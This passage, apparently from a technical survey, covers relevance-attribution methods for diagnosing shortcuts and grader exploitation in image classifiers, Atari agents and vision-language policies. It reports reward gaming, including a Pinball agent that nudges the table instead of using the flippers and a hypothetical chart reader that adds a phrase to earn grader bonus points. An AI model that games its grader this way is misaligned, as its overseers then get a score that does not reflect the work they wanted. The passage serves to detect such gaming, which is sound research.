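For example, with $a = (2, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)$, the two neurons have relevances of 2 and 1. But the relevance is 3 along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 0 along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the two apparent contributions are a single one that the neurons share.

The method divides the layer into a fixed number of perpendicular subspaces and adjusts them until each has very high relevance on some images, while keeping total relevance balanced between them. The subspaces' relevances add up to the layer's total. For the label "basketball", four subspaces corresponded roughly to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

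Chormai and colleagues tested this on a known shortcut: VGG-16 used watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. They divided a layer into four subspaces, inspected example images and saw that one subspace responded to the watermark. Its relevance separated pictures with the watermark from those without it with an AUROC of 0.909. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the watermark scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best of SpRAy's four clusters reached 0.842. The difference is moderate and comes from one artefact in one network, but Chormai and colleagues expect a larger advantage for cues that move around the image.

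A subspace can also be used to correct the classifier quickly. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures that didn't show cartons, accuracy on a set of easily confused labels fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the unusually high relevance of the watermark subspace from the carton score recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the network's last layer on pictures with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but that requires producing such pictures.

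### Shortcuts learned without labels

A model can also inherit a shortcut from its pretrained vision encoder. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in encoders trained without labels. Such an encoder doesn't produce a score for a class like "horse", so they explained the similarity between its representations of two images instead. They used BiLRP, which divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

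A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. The X-rays came from two sources, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. The classifier labelled every X-ray from that source correctly. On the other, more varied source, its balanced accuracy was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who didn't have it. Applying BiLRP to the encoder showed that it represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text written on them.

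CLIP, a general encoder trained to match images with captions, had a similar weakness. It matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched the pictures by the trucks. But on pictures of people holding fish, all three responded to the people, not the fish.

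Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how the encoders learn. Text and faces help to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training encourages it to emphasise them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough for that. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, because CLIP also learned from captions that weren't used to train the other two. If the explanation is right, rebalancing the pictures for a later task may not be enough, because the encoder may already have discarded much of the information about the fish.

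They found another such weakness in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each new picture with pictures of faultless products. Its relevance maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the relevance came from fine, grainy detail in the background. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a better method, which smooths out this detail, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

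## What relevance maps show about policies

Unlike an image classifier, a game-playing agent trains against a score, which it may learn to exploit. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP and SpRAy to their horse and aeroplane classifiers and to two agents that played the Atari games Video Pinball and Breakout. The Pinball agent had found a loophole.

### The Pinball agent

The agent sees the last four frames of the game, estimates the total future score (Q-value) for each possible action, and normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to trace this highest Q-value back to the pixels. They set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so the maps leave out any evidence against a high score.

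Early in the game, the relevance maps highlighted the ball and a pipe at the top right of the table. The agent steered the ball through this pipe exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase, the maps also highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the agent then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly, scoring every time. The maps never highlighted the flippers, which players use to stop the ball from falling out at the bottom.

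The agent kept the ball in play without flippers by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty for nudging too much. The researchers discovered this by replaying the games. A relevance map can't show it, because the map highlights pixels on the screen and nudging is an action with no pixels of its own.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that someone who only watched the agent play would need many more games to notice that it ignores the flippers. That seems right, but a log of the agent's actions would have shown this as quickly as the maps did. The maps added more by suggesting that the agent used the icons to track its progress, which no action log could show.

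SpRAy divided about 95 seconds of play into three main clusters. One covered the attempts to reach the right-hand pipe, and the other two covered play around the left-hand pipe, with the ball high or low. The clusters are phases of the game, and the agent nudged the table in all of them, so none separates the loophole from ordinary play. In the horse pictures, clustering could pick out the source tag because only a fifth of them had one. If a policy uses a strategy all the time, an investigator would need maps from another policy or an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

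In their discussion, Lapuschkin and colleagues list the Pinball loophole beside the two classifier failures. The maps pointed to something unexpected in each case, but people supplied the labels after looking elsewhere:

| Case | What the maps showed | What people found out | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Relevance on a corner of the picture | About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag there | Dataset artefact |
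| Pinball | No relevance on the flippers | The agent nudges the table, and the game tolerates it | Game loophole |
| Aeroplanes | Relevance along the borders | Software had padded the pictures | Training artefact |

Whether the Pinball agent exploited its grader also depends on what the designers intended. It did if they wanted play that would work on a real table, which would tilt after a few strong nudges, but not if they only wanted a high score.

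### Relevance during training in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and scores quickly without any help from the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked how the agent came to use this strategy. They trained six agents, saved 200 checkpoints of each, and measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

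$$r = \frac{R_{\text{object}} / R_{\text{frame}}}{S_{\text{object}} / S_{\text{frame}}}.$$

Here $R$ is a region's relevance and $S$ is its area. An object that covers 2 per cent of the frame and receives 6 per cent of the relevance has $r = 3$. Every checkpoint received the same frames, recorded from a fully trained agent, so any change in $r$ came from the network, not the frames.

The ball gained relevance before the agents could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later (an epoch was 100,000 training updates). The tunnel's relevance rose from about the 40th epoch to the 80th, as the agents began to dig. A smaller network never made this shift and kept playing below human level. The findings also depended on the attribution method, since gradient maps of the same agents never highlighted the tunnel.

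People accept tunnelling as good play because skilled human players do it. The rise in relevance doesn't show that tunnelling is legitimate, since a loophole that an agent discovered halfway through training could produce a similar curve. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss tunnelling and nudging together when they ask whether the agents are cheating.

A lack of relevance is just as ambiguous. The flippers lacked relevance when the agent had a winning strategy, but relevance can also be missing when an agent is simply unable to do something. When few bricks remain and the Breakout agent loses a ball, it sometimes fails to launch the next one. It keeps choosing to move right although the paddle is already at the edge, and the paddle receives almost no relevance. The proposed explanation is that training included too few examples with a nearly empty wall.

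### Testing claims by changing the game

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the horse classifier's shortcut by editing pictures, and claims about agents need similar tests. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, proposed using saliency maps, which are heatmaps of what matters to a model, to check whether agents make decisions for the right reasons. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used such maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments only collected more maps.

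Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own using Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. Many saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces screens that the game could never show. Moving an object within the game produces a normal screen, so the agent's reaction is easier to interpret. For each test, they made one map based on gradients, one based on blurring, and one based on masking whole objects, but they did not use LRP.

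In the Breakout test, the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the salience should move with the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the salience depended heavily on location.

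The original map could still be right, because the agent may have relied on the tunnel, but only where it usually digs one. The map doesn't show that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. The same caution applies to Lapuschkin and colleagues' Breakout result, because they measured the tunnel only in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. A network that relied on gaps only at the edges could produce the same curve as one that relied on gaps anywhere.

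The other two tests used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Amidar always responds to the same moves in the same way, so an agent could use the score to work out how far along a memorised route it was. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
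- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- counting down from 3,000

All four alterations to the display affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The agent therefore depended on the display, and the maps correctly highlighted it. But the salience of the score hardly changed, even though some alterations reduced reward far more than others. Changes in salience correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27 across the four alterations), so the maps identified a cue without showing how the agent used it.

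The last claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close, since nearby enemies had looked more salient to the researchers in the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and salience. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps exploratory, meaning that they can suggest a hypothesis but only an experiment can confirm it. Three claims about two games are a small sample, and LRP might have done better on some of the claims. Their recommendation is still easy to follow. For example, to test whether the Pinball agent uses the icons to track its progress, one could change the icons and leave the ball where it is.

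### Editing a CoinRun agent

An investigator can also test a map by changing the network. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues later moved the coin. They explained the agent's value estimate, which here is roughly its estimated probability of reaching the coin. Their method, Integrated Gradients, increases the activations $A$ of a chosen layer from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way:

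$$R = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ computes the value estimate from the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The entries of $R$ add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so together they account for the difference between the network's estimate and the one it would give if the layer's activations were all zero. Hilton and colleagues then combined the layer's channels into a few features, several of which clearly detected objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

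Relevance maps helped explain individual errors. The value estimate once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the agent's own figure for a buzzsaw.

To check the features, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received one of them. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

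| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures predicted from the map, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap. The smaller rise for enemies moving right may be because enemies can change direction. In the last row, the edited agent hit far fewer buzzsaws than an agent that couldn't see them at all, so it must have had other ways to detect them that the maps missed.

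Hilton and colleagues warn that the sign of an attribution can be misleading, since buzzsaws sometimes received positive values. They suspect that this happens when two features usually appear together. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, which always has a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, it would behave the same on ordinary levels, but the maps would differ. A map from ordinary levels might therefore give the coin a large positive value without showing what the agent would do if someone moved it.

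Maps were also harder to read when the agent had overfitted. An agent trained on only 100 levels completed almost all of them but only about 62 per cent of new ones, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. When two researchers rated how many of its features made sense, one said 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. This disagreement is a problem because overfitted agents are the kind an investigator would want to diagnose.

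### Choosing the output to explain

A classifier has an obvious output to explain, the score for the label it chose, but a policy may have several, and their maps can disagree. Langosco and colleagues found this in their CoinRun agent, which has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates value. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin, although they couldn't rule out that the coin mattered too. A direct comparison across 950 images was clearer. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

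The agent's actions followed a different cue from its value estimate. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. An investigator who relied on the value maps would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Many vision-language policies have no value estimate, because training compares each response with its group's average instead.

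A relevance map of the chosen action may not explain why the agent chose it. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a trained agent's Q-values usually differ only slightly between actions. If the best action has a Q-value of 10.0 and the worst 9.9, a map of the best one mostly explains why the agent expects a high score whatever it does. Explaining the difference between the two Q-values reveals more about the choice. In Breakout, this difference became large mainly when a falling ball came close to the paddle, so those frames are the most informative to explain.

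The same problem arises with a single answer token. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a chart reader answers "March", with "April" as the runner-up, and that attribution divides the logits like this:

| Output explained | Total | From the question | From the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "March" | 10 | 8 | 2 |
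| Logit of "April" | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| "March" minus "April" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The question makes any month likely, so it supplies 80 per cent of the logit of "March". But it doesn't favour either of the two months being compared, so the choice between them comes entirely from the image. A map of the "March" logit alone would wrongly suggest that the policy hardly uses the chart. With LRP, the map of the difference between the two logits is one month's map minus the other's, as long as both use the same rules.

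A relevance map can also explain a whole response. The response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its map is the sum of their maps. The answer may be only one token out of 100, and many of the others may just continue a familiar phrase, so the combined map could show heavy reliance on text even if the answer came from the image. But a map of the answer alone may look sound when the policy reads the right bar and then invents a number in its explanation. Only a map of that number could show where it came from.

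Robot policies often output continuous movement commands. If a command of −0.3 means "move left", the relevance adds up to −0.3, and evidence for moving left appears as negative relevance. If the command is 0, meaning "stay still", the relevance adds up to zero, even when staying still is the important decision. One way around this is to explain a difference between actions, such as the one Fang and colleagues computed between a robot's action with the instruction and its action without it.

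### Dividing relevance between image and text

A vision-language policy feeds visual and text tokens into its language model together. An investigator can measure how much an output depended on the image by stopping the backward pass at the language model's input and adding up the relevance of the visual tokens and the text tokens separately. The pass needs to continue through the vision encoder only to show which parts of the image were relevant. In Qwen3-VL, the visual total must also include the relevance that reaches the image features fed directly into the language model's first three layers.

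The image's share of the relevance depends on how positive and negative scores are combined. If the visual tokens receive 5 and −4 and the text receives 2, the image accounts for one third of the net relevance but 82 per cent of the total magnitude. Net relevance measures how far the image pushed the output in one direction, while magnitude also counts evidence that cancelled out. A comparison between policies should use the same measure for both.

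Text that the policy generated itself is a further complication. Suppose a chart reader first writes "the bar for March is tallest" and then answers "March". The answer may depend mostly on the word "March" in the explanation. The program chose that word and fed it back as a new input, so a map of the answer treats it as a starting point and doesn't explain why the policy wrote it. The investigator needs a second map for the earlier word. If the answer owes 10 per cent of its relevance directly to the image and 90 per cent to the earlier word, which in turn owes 70 per cent to the image, a rough estimate of the image's full share is

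$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.73.$$

This is an approximation, because the two maps explain different outputs. But without the second map, an answer that came mainly from the chart would look as if it came from text.

Even an accurate relevance share can't show whether a policy read its answer from the image or recalled it from training. Attribution divides an output among the current inputs, which don't include knowledge stored in the network's weights. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "watching TV" on Jiang and colleagues' redrawn chart, it may have recognised the chart and recalled the original answer. The image could then receive high relevance for triggering that memory, even though the policy never read the new data.

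### Relevance through attention layers

Attention layers, which let each token draw on information from others, need new LRP rules. For each token, such a layer computes a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with the other tokens' keys gives a set of logits, and a function called softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the values:

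$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. In an ordinary layer, LRP divides relevance among activations multiplied by fixed weights. In attention, the weights $A$ also depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for how much relevance to assign to them.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all relevance through the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits relevance equally between the weights and the values. The weights' half then passes back through softmax, and what remains is split equally between queries and keys.

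The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP affects how relevance is divided between image and text. Suppose the question determines the query, and a bar in the chart supplies the key and the value. CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the image. AttnLRP assigns half to the image through the value. If the other half passed through softmax undiminished, the key and the query would each receive a quarter, giving the image 75 per cent and the question 25. Both results are defensible, since the question determines where the model attends and the bar supplies the information there.

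In practice, softmax can absorb much of the relevance. For a logit $x_i$ with attention weight $s_i$, AttnLRP's rule is

$$R_i^{\text{logit}} = x_i\left(R_i^{\text{weight}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{weight}}\right).$$

If two tokens each have a logit of 2 and a softmax weight of 0.5, and each weight receives a relevance of 1, then each logit receives $2 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 2) = 0$. The rule assigns the missing relevance to a hidden constant, because softmax gives positive weights even when every logit is zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that removing a token can still have a large effect here, because the logits may be both similar and large.

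They also show that splitting relevance equally can give different maps for the same function. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the output, but it does affect the relevance:

| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
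| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when one input is removed, here by setting it to zero. It depends only on what the network computes, but it needs a separate run for every input, whereas LRP needs a single backward pass for each output.

### Whether the maps are faithful

Faithfulness tests measure how well a map matches what the model depends on. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP beat existing methods on three language models (LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5) and on vision transformers, which process images with attention layers. They also tested its attributions by changing the model, as with the CoinRun edits. They used AttnLRP to find relevant neurons in a language model, then changed those neurons. The model had completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". Disabling one neuron and activating others changed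 the completion to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

You et al. found a less favourable result for AttnLRP with BERT, a language model that they trained to classify film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP does better on tests that remove or add many inputs in order of relevance, so which method looks more faithful depends on the test. Ignoring the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the earlier ones.

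Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. If the question's wording and the chart both reveal the answer, removing either one may not change the policy's answer, and leave-one-out would then score both near zero. Vision-language policies often get such questions, so a useful test would also remove both together, or change the chart to contradict the wording.

Good results on language models and vision transformers separately don't guarantee a reliable map for a model that joins them. Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in maps of vision transformers and reduced it with a special rule that language models didn't need. A combined model would probably need different rules for its vision and language parts. *DynamicLRP*, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), can make this easier to set up by working through the individual operations that a program records as it runs the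 model, but someone still has to choose a sound rule for each operation.

Some versions of LRP also leave out parts of the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks between attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing methods also ignored position codes, which mark each token's place in the sequence, and so lost the relevance that depends on position. This could matter a great deal for video, because Rahman found that Molmo2 gets the order of frames mainly from its position codes. A map without them might highlight the right frames but not show how the model determined their order.

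## How relevance evidence could separate the two failures

Relevance maps can show what a policy's output depended on, and clustering can sort many maps into a few strategies. The argument for using them to diagnose a vision-language policy has four premises:

1. Grader exploitation and dataset shortcuts rely on different features of the input or the response.
2. Attribution finds the features that a response relied on.
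3. Clustering groups responses by strategy.
4. An investigator can trace each cluster to a flaw in the grader or a flaw in the data.

If all four premises were true, an investigator could cluster the maps of a few thousand responses and know which repair each cluster needed. Each premise holds only in some cases. When one fails, further comparisons, such as editing the image or rescoring the response with a better grader, can sometimes make up for it.

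### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a policy sees a chart of five coloured bars, each labelled with a month, and must name the month with the tallest bar. The tallest bar is red in 900 of the 1,000 training charts. The grader gives 1 point for the right month and another 0.5 points if the response contains the phrase "as shown in the chart". The designers want the policy to compare the heights of the bars and don't care whether it uses the phrase.

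After training, the policy always names the month of the red bar and always adds the phrase. Naming that month is a dataset shortcut, and adding the phrase is grader exploitation. On the training charts, this policy scores an average of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1.4$ points. A policy that reads every chart correctly but leaves out the phrase scores only 1.

The grader gives no credit for naming the red bar on the other 100 charts, but that may not be enough to correct the shortcut. If all eight responses to such a chart name the red bar and include the phrase, they all score 0.5. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the chart.

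### When one cue serves both failures

In the example, the shortcut relies on a colour and the exploit on a phrase. Both could rely on the colour if we replaced the answer checker with a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers about the same charts. The preferred answer usually names the red bar, so the reward model may learn to reward naming it.

The policy's reliance on red is then both failures. It is a dataset shortcut because red predicts the right answer in the training charts, and grader exploitation because the reward model also rewards naming the red bar on the 100 charts where that is wrong. A relevance map would highlight the red bar for either failure.

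Such overlaps are plausible. Li and colleagues found that reward models pick up text patterns from their preference data, and a policy that learns from similar data could pick up the same ones. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler overlap, in which the grader gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer that came from the diagram. If the question's wording makes the guess easy, a policy that relies on the wording exploits flaws in both the dataset and the grader.

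An investigator therefore can't assume that the two failures will produce different kinds of map. In the example, the colour and the phrase are easy to tell apart only because the answer checker ignores colour.

### What a map of the response can miss

Current attribution methods tend to understate the role of the image. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including AttnLRP, on vision-language models that write out their reasoning. When these methods ranked image and text tokens together, few image tokens came near the top. In one case, the model's answer depended on an officer's cap, but direct attribution ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Much of the cap's influence passed through words in the written reasoning, such as "badge". Following only the strongest path through these words raised the cap to 51st, and adding up all the paths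 raised it to 2nd.

Their method, VTRACE, starts with a matrix $W$ that holds the direct contribution of each token to each later one. The entries of $W^2$ cover paths with one token in between, those of $W^3$ cover paths with two, and so on. The total is

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count. With $\gamma = 1$ and only one word between the image and the answer, this amounts to combining a map of the answer with a map of that word. The full sum extends the calculation to paths through any number of words.

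VTRACE also rescales the image scores by masking the image, the text and then both. Let $D$ be the resulting fall in the response's log-probability. The image's contribution is

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\right).$$

If the falls are 4 for the image, 6 for the text and 8 for both, the image contributes 3 and the text 5. The separate falls add up to 10 rather than 8 because the image and text carry some of the same information, and the formula divides this overlap of 2 equally between them.

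To test the rankings, Yuan and colleagues restored masked tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 0.610, compared with 0.602 without the rescaling and 0.470 without the indirect paths through the explanation. The indirect paths therefore mattered much more than the rescaling. The test may favour VTRACE slightly, because the rescaling also uses masking.

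Even an accurate map of the whole response would mix tokens that depend on the image with many that don't. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for each token by comparing the model's predictions with the real image $I$ and with an uninformative version $I'$:

$$S = \sum_y P(y \mid I) \log \frac{P(y \mid I)}{P(y \mid I')}.$$

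The sum runs over all possible next tokens $y$. On visual mathematics problems, most tokens had a low $S$. Those with a high $S$ were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports a similarly uneven pattern when the image is removed completely.

In the red-bar example, the policy might give "March" a probability of 0.9 with the chart and 0.2 without it. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, $S$ is about 1.15. After the word "as", the probability of "shown" might be 0.99 with the chart and 0.98 without it, which gives an $S$ of about 0.003. The rewarded phrase would therefore depend very little on the image. A low $S$ doesn't identify the phrase as an exploit, because most harmless words have a low $S$ too.

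The colour shortcut would produce a high $S$, since the policy must look at the chart to find the red bar. Huang and colleagues use $S$ to give more weight to responses that depend on the image, which helps against guessing from text but might not discourage this shortcut. To detect the shortcut, an investigator needs to know whether the answer depends on the bar's colour or its height.

Attention weights can't replace relevance maps, although they take less compute to obtain. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how much attention each part of several models gave to the image and how much that part contributed to the output.

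### A policy with only one strategy

Clustering needs some variation between responses, but the trained policy in the example adds the phrase to every response, so no cluster lacks it. The Pinball agent that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied posed the same problem because it nudged the table throughout the game. Exploits this common also occur in vision-language policies. Yao and colleagues report that their worst training setups produced "near-total template collapse", with the policy giving much the same response whatever the input. An exploit that a policy uses only when it is unsure of the answer would be easier to find.

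The colour shortcut is hard to find for a different reason. In 900 charts, the red bar is the tallest, so maps could show high relevance on that bar whether the policy compares heights or looks for red. Concept relevance propagation might help if the policy's vision encoder has separate channels for colour and height. Otherwise, the investigator needs maps from the 100 exceptions or from recoloured charts.

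Clusters may also reflect the layout of the charts. If the tallest bar can be in any of five positions, SpRAy's grid could produce five clusters for a single strategy. An investigator could avoid this by adding up the relevance within each meaningful part, such as the red bar, the tallest bar, the question and the earlier words of the response, and then clustering the totals. But the investigator would have to choose the parts, and the totals could hide a cue that nobody thought of.

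### Comparisons that could identify the cause

Even a clean cluster shows only what a group of responses has in common. Five comparisons could help to trace it to the grader or the data:

| Comparison | Grader exploitation predicts | Dataset shortcut predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's relevance against the grader's, on the same response | The grader's score depends on a feature that the designers don't value | The policy's answer depends on the cue, but the grader's score does not | The grader and the policy may have learned the same cue |
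| Maps pooled from before and after reinforcement learning | A new cluster appears | The cluster was there before, if the shortcut came from SFT | Reinforcement learning may strengthen an old shortcut or teach a new one |
| Cue moved or removed in the image | An exploit based on wording stays | The answer changes with the cue | The edit may leave other cues or make the image unnatural |
| Response edited, then scored by grader and oracle | Only the grader's score changes | The two scores change together | The edit may change something else, or the oracle may share the grader's flaw |
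| Retraining with a new grader or new data | The new grader removes the behaviour | The new data remove it | The change may be too small, or each flaw may sustain the behaviour alone |

The retraining test is the most direct because it changes the suspected cause, but it requires the most resources. The other tests can narrow down what to change. The tests are most useful together because they fail for different reasons.

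### Relevance maps of graders

If the grader is a written rule, an investigator can read it, but learned graders are harder to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made saliency maps of several learned graders. They believed they were the first to use neural-network interpretability methods on reward functions.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid earns 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The reward model receives the grid before and after each move, and it needs both to apply the correct rule because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the maps showed that the model was sensitive mainly to the grid after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal was still visible and 1 if not, and they confirmed this with hand-made inputs. When they removed the goal, the model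 gave a score near 1. When they added a second goal, it gave a score near 0 even if the agent had just reached the first one.

They then trained policies in a grid that always had two goals. Policies trained on the flawed reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. In this grid, the flawed reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still earned the most.

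A reward model for the Atari game Seaquest was most sensitive to the displayed score, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the reward model there relied on the ball instead. This is a dataset shortcut in a grader, and it involves the same kind of cue that Atrey and colleagues found in a policy, their Amidar agent. When Michaud and colleagues hid the display, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, but it could still train a policy:

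| Seaquest | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the display lowered the results with both rewards. The policy trained on the learned reward reached 41 per cent of the other policy's result with the display visible and 58 per cent with it hidden. So a cue can dominate a grader's relevance map even if removing it doesn't have a correspondingly large effect on the policy.

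This is partly because many changes to a reward, such as adding 10 to every score, don't affect which behaviour earns the most. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before drawing it, and find that the result is often much easier to understand.

A similar step suits training that compares responses within a group. Suppose a learned grader scores two responses to the same chart, and attribution divides the scores like this:

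| | Total | Chart and question | Answer | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with the phrase | 7.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response without it | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The chart and question supply 80 per cent of the first score, but they contribute equally to both scores, so the whole difference comes from the phrase and only the phrase can affect the advantages. Maps of a grader should therefore explain the difference in score between two responses in a group, for the same reason that maps of a policy should explain the difference between two answers.

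Researchers have already developed efficient ways to attribute a grader's score to the words of a response, although mostly as training methods. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much the score would change if a meaningless token replaced each token:

$$\Delta r_t \approx (e_t - e_{\text{null}})^\top \nabla_{e_t} r.$$

Here $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$, $e_{\text{null}}$ represents the meaningless token, and the gradient measures how sensitive the score $r$ is to $e_t$. Estimating relevance this way avoids running the grader again for every token. Wu and colleagues turn the estimates into separate rewards for each token. For the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this improved results on the benchmark MathVista by 4.9 per cent compared with rewarding only the outcome. If the grader overvalued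 a phrase, though, the method would presumably direct the reward to it. An investigator could use the same estimates to find the phrase.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) similarly attributes a model judge's verdict to the tokens of the response. It then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are convenient as rewards, but the unconverted scores would be more informative for diagnosis, because the conversion gives a positive share even to a token that counted against the response.

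Attribution inside a grader can be badly wrong about which components affect the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) divided the scores of two text reward models among their internal components, then replaced each component's activations with those from a different response and measured how much the score changed. The rankings by attribution and by measured effect had an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. In one example, the last layers had the highest attribution but almost no effect, while the first layer had the largest effect. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, and maps of input words may be more reliable than maps of components. Still, the result is a good reason to edit the response and score it again.

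### Editing the chart or the response

In the red-bar example, two simple edits separate the failures. In one such chart, March's bar is the tallest and is red, and the policy responds "March, as shown in the chart". The investigator can recolour the chart so that April's bar is red, without changing the heights, and run the policy again. They can also delete "as shown in the chart" from the original response and score the rest.

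| Test | Response | Grader | Oracle |
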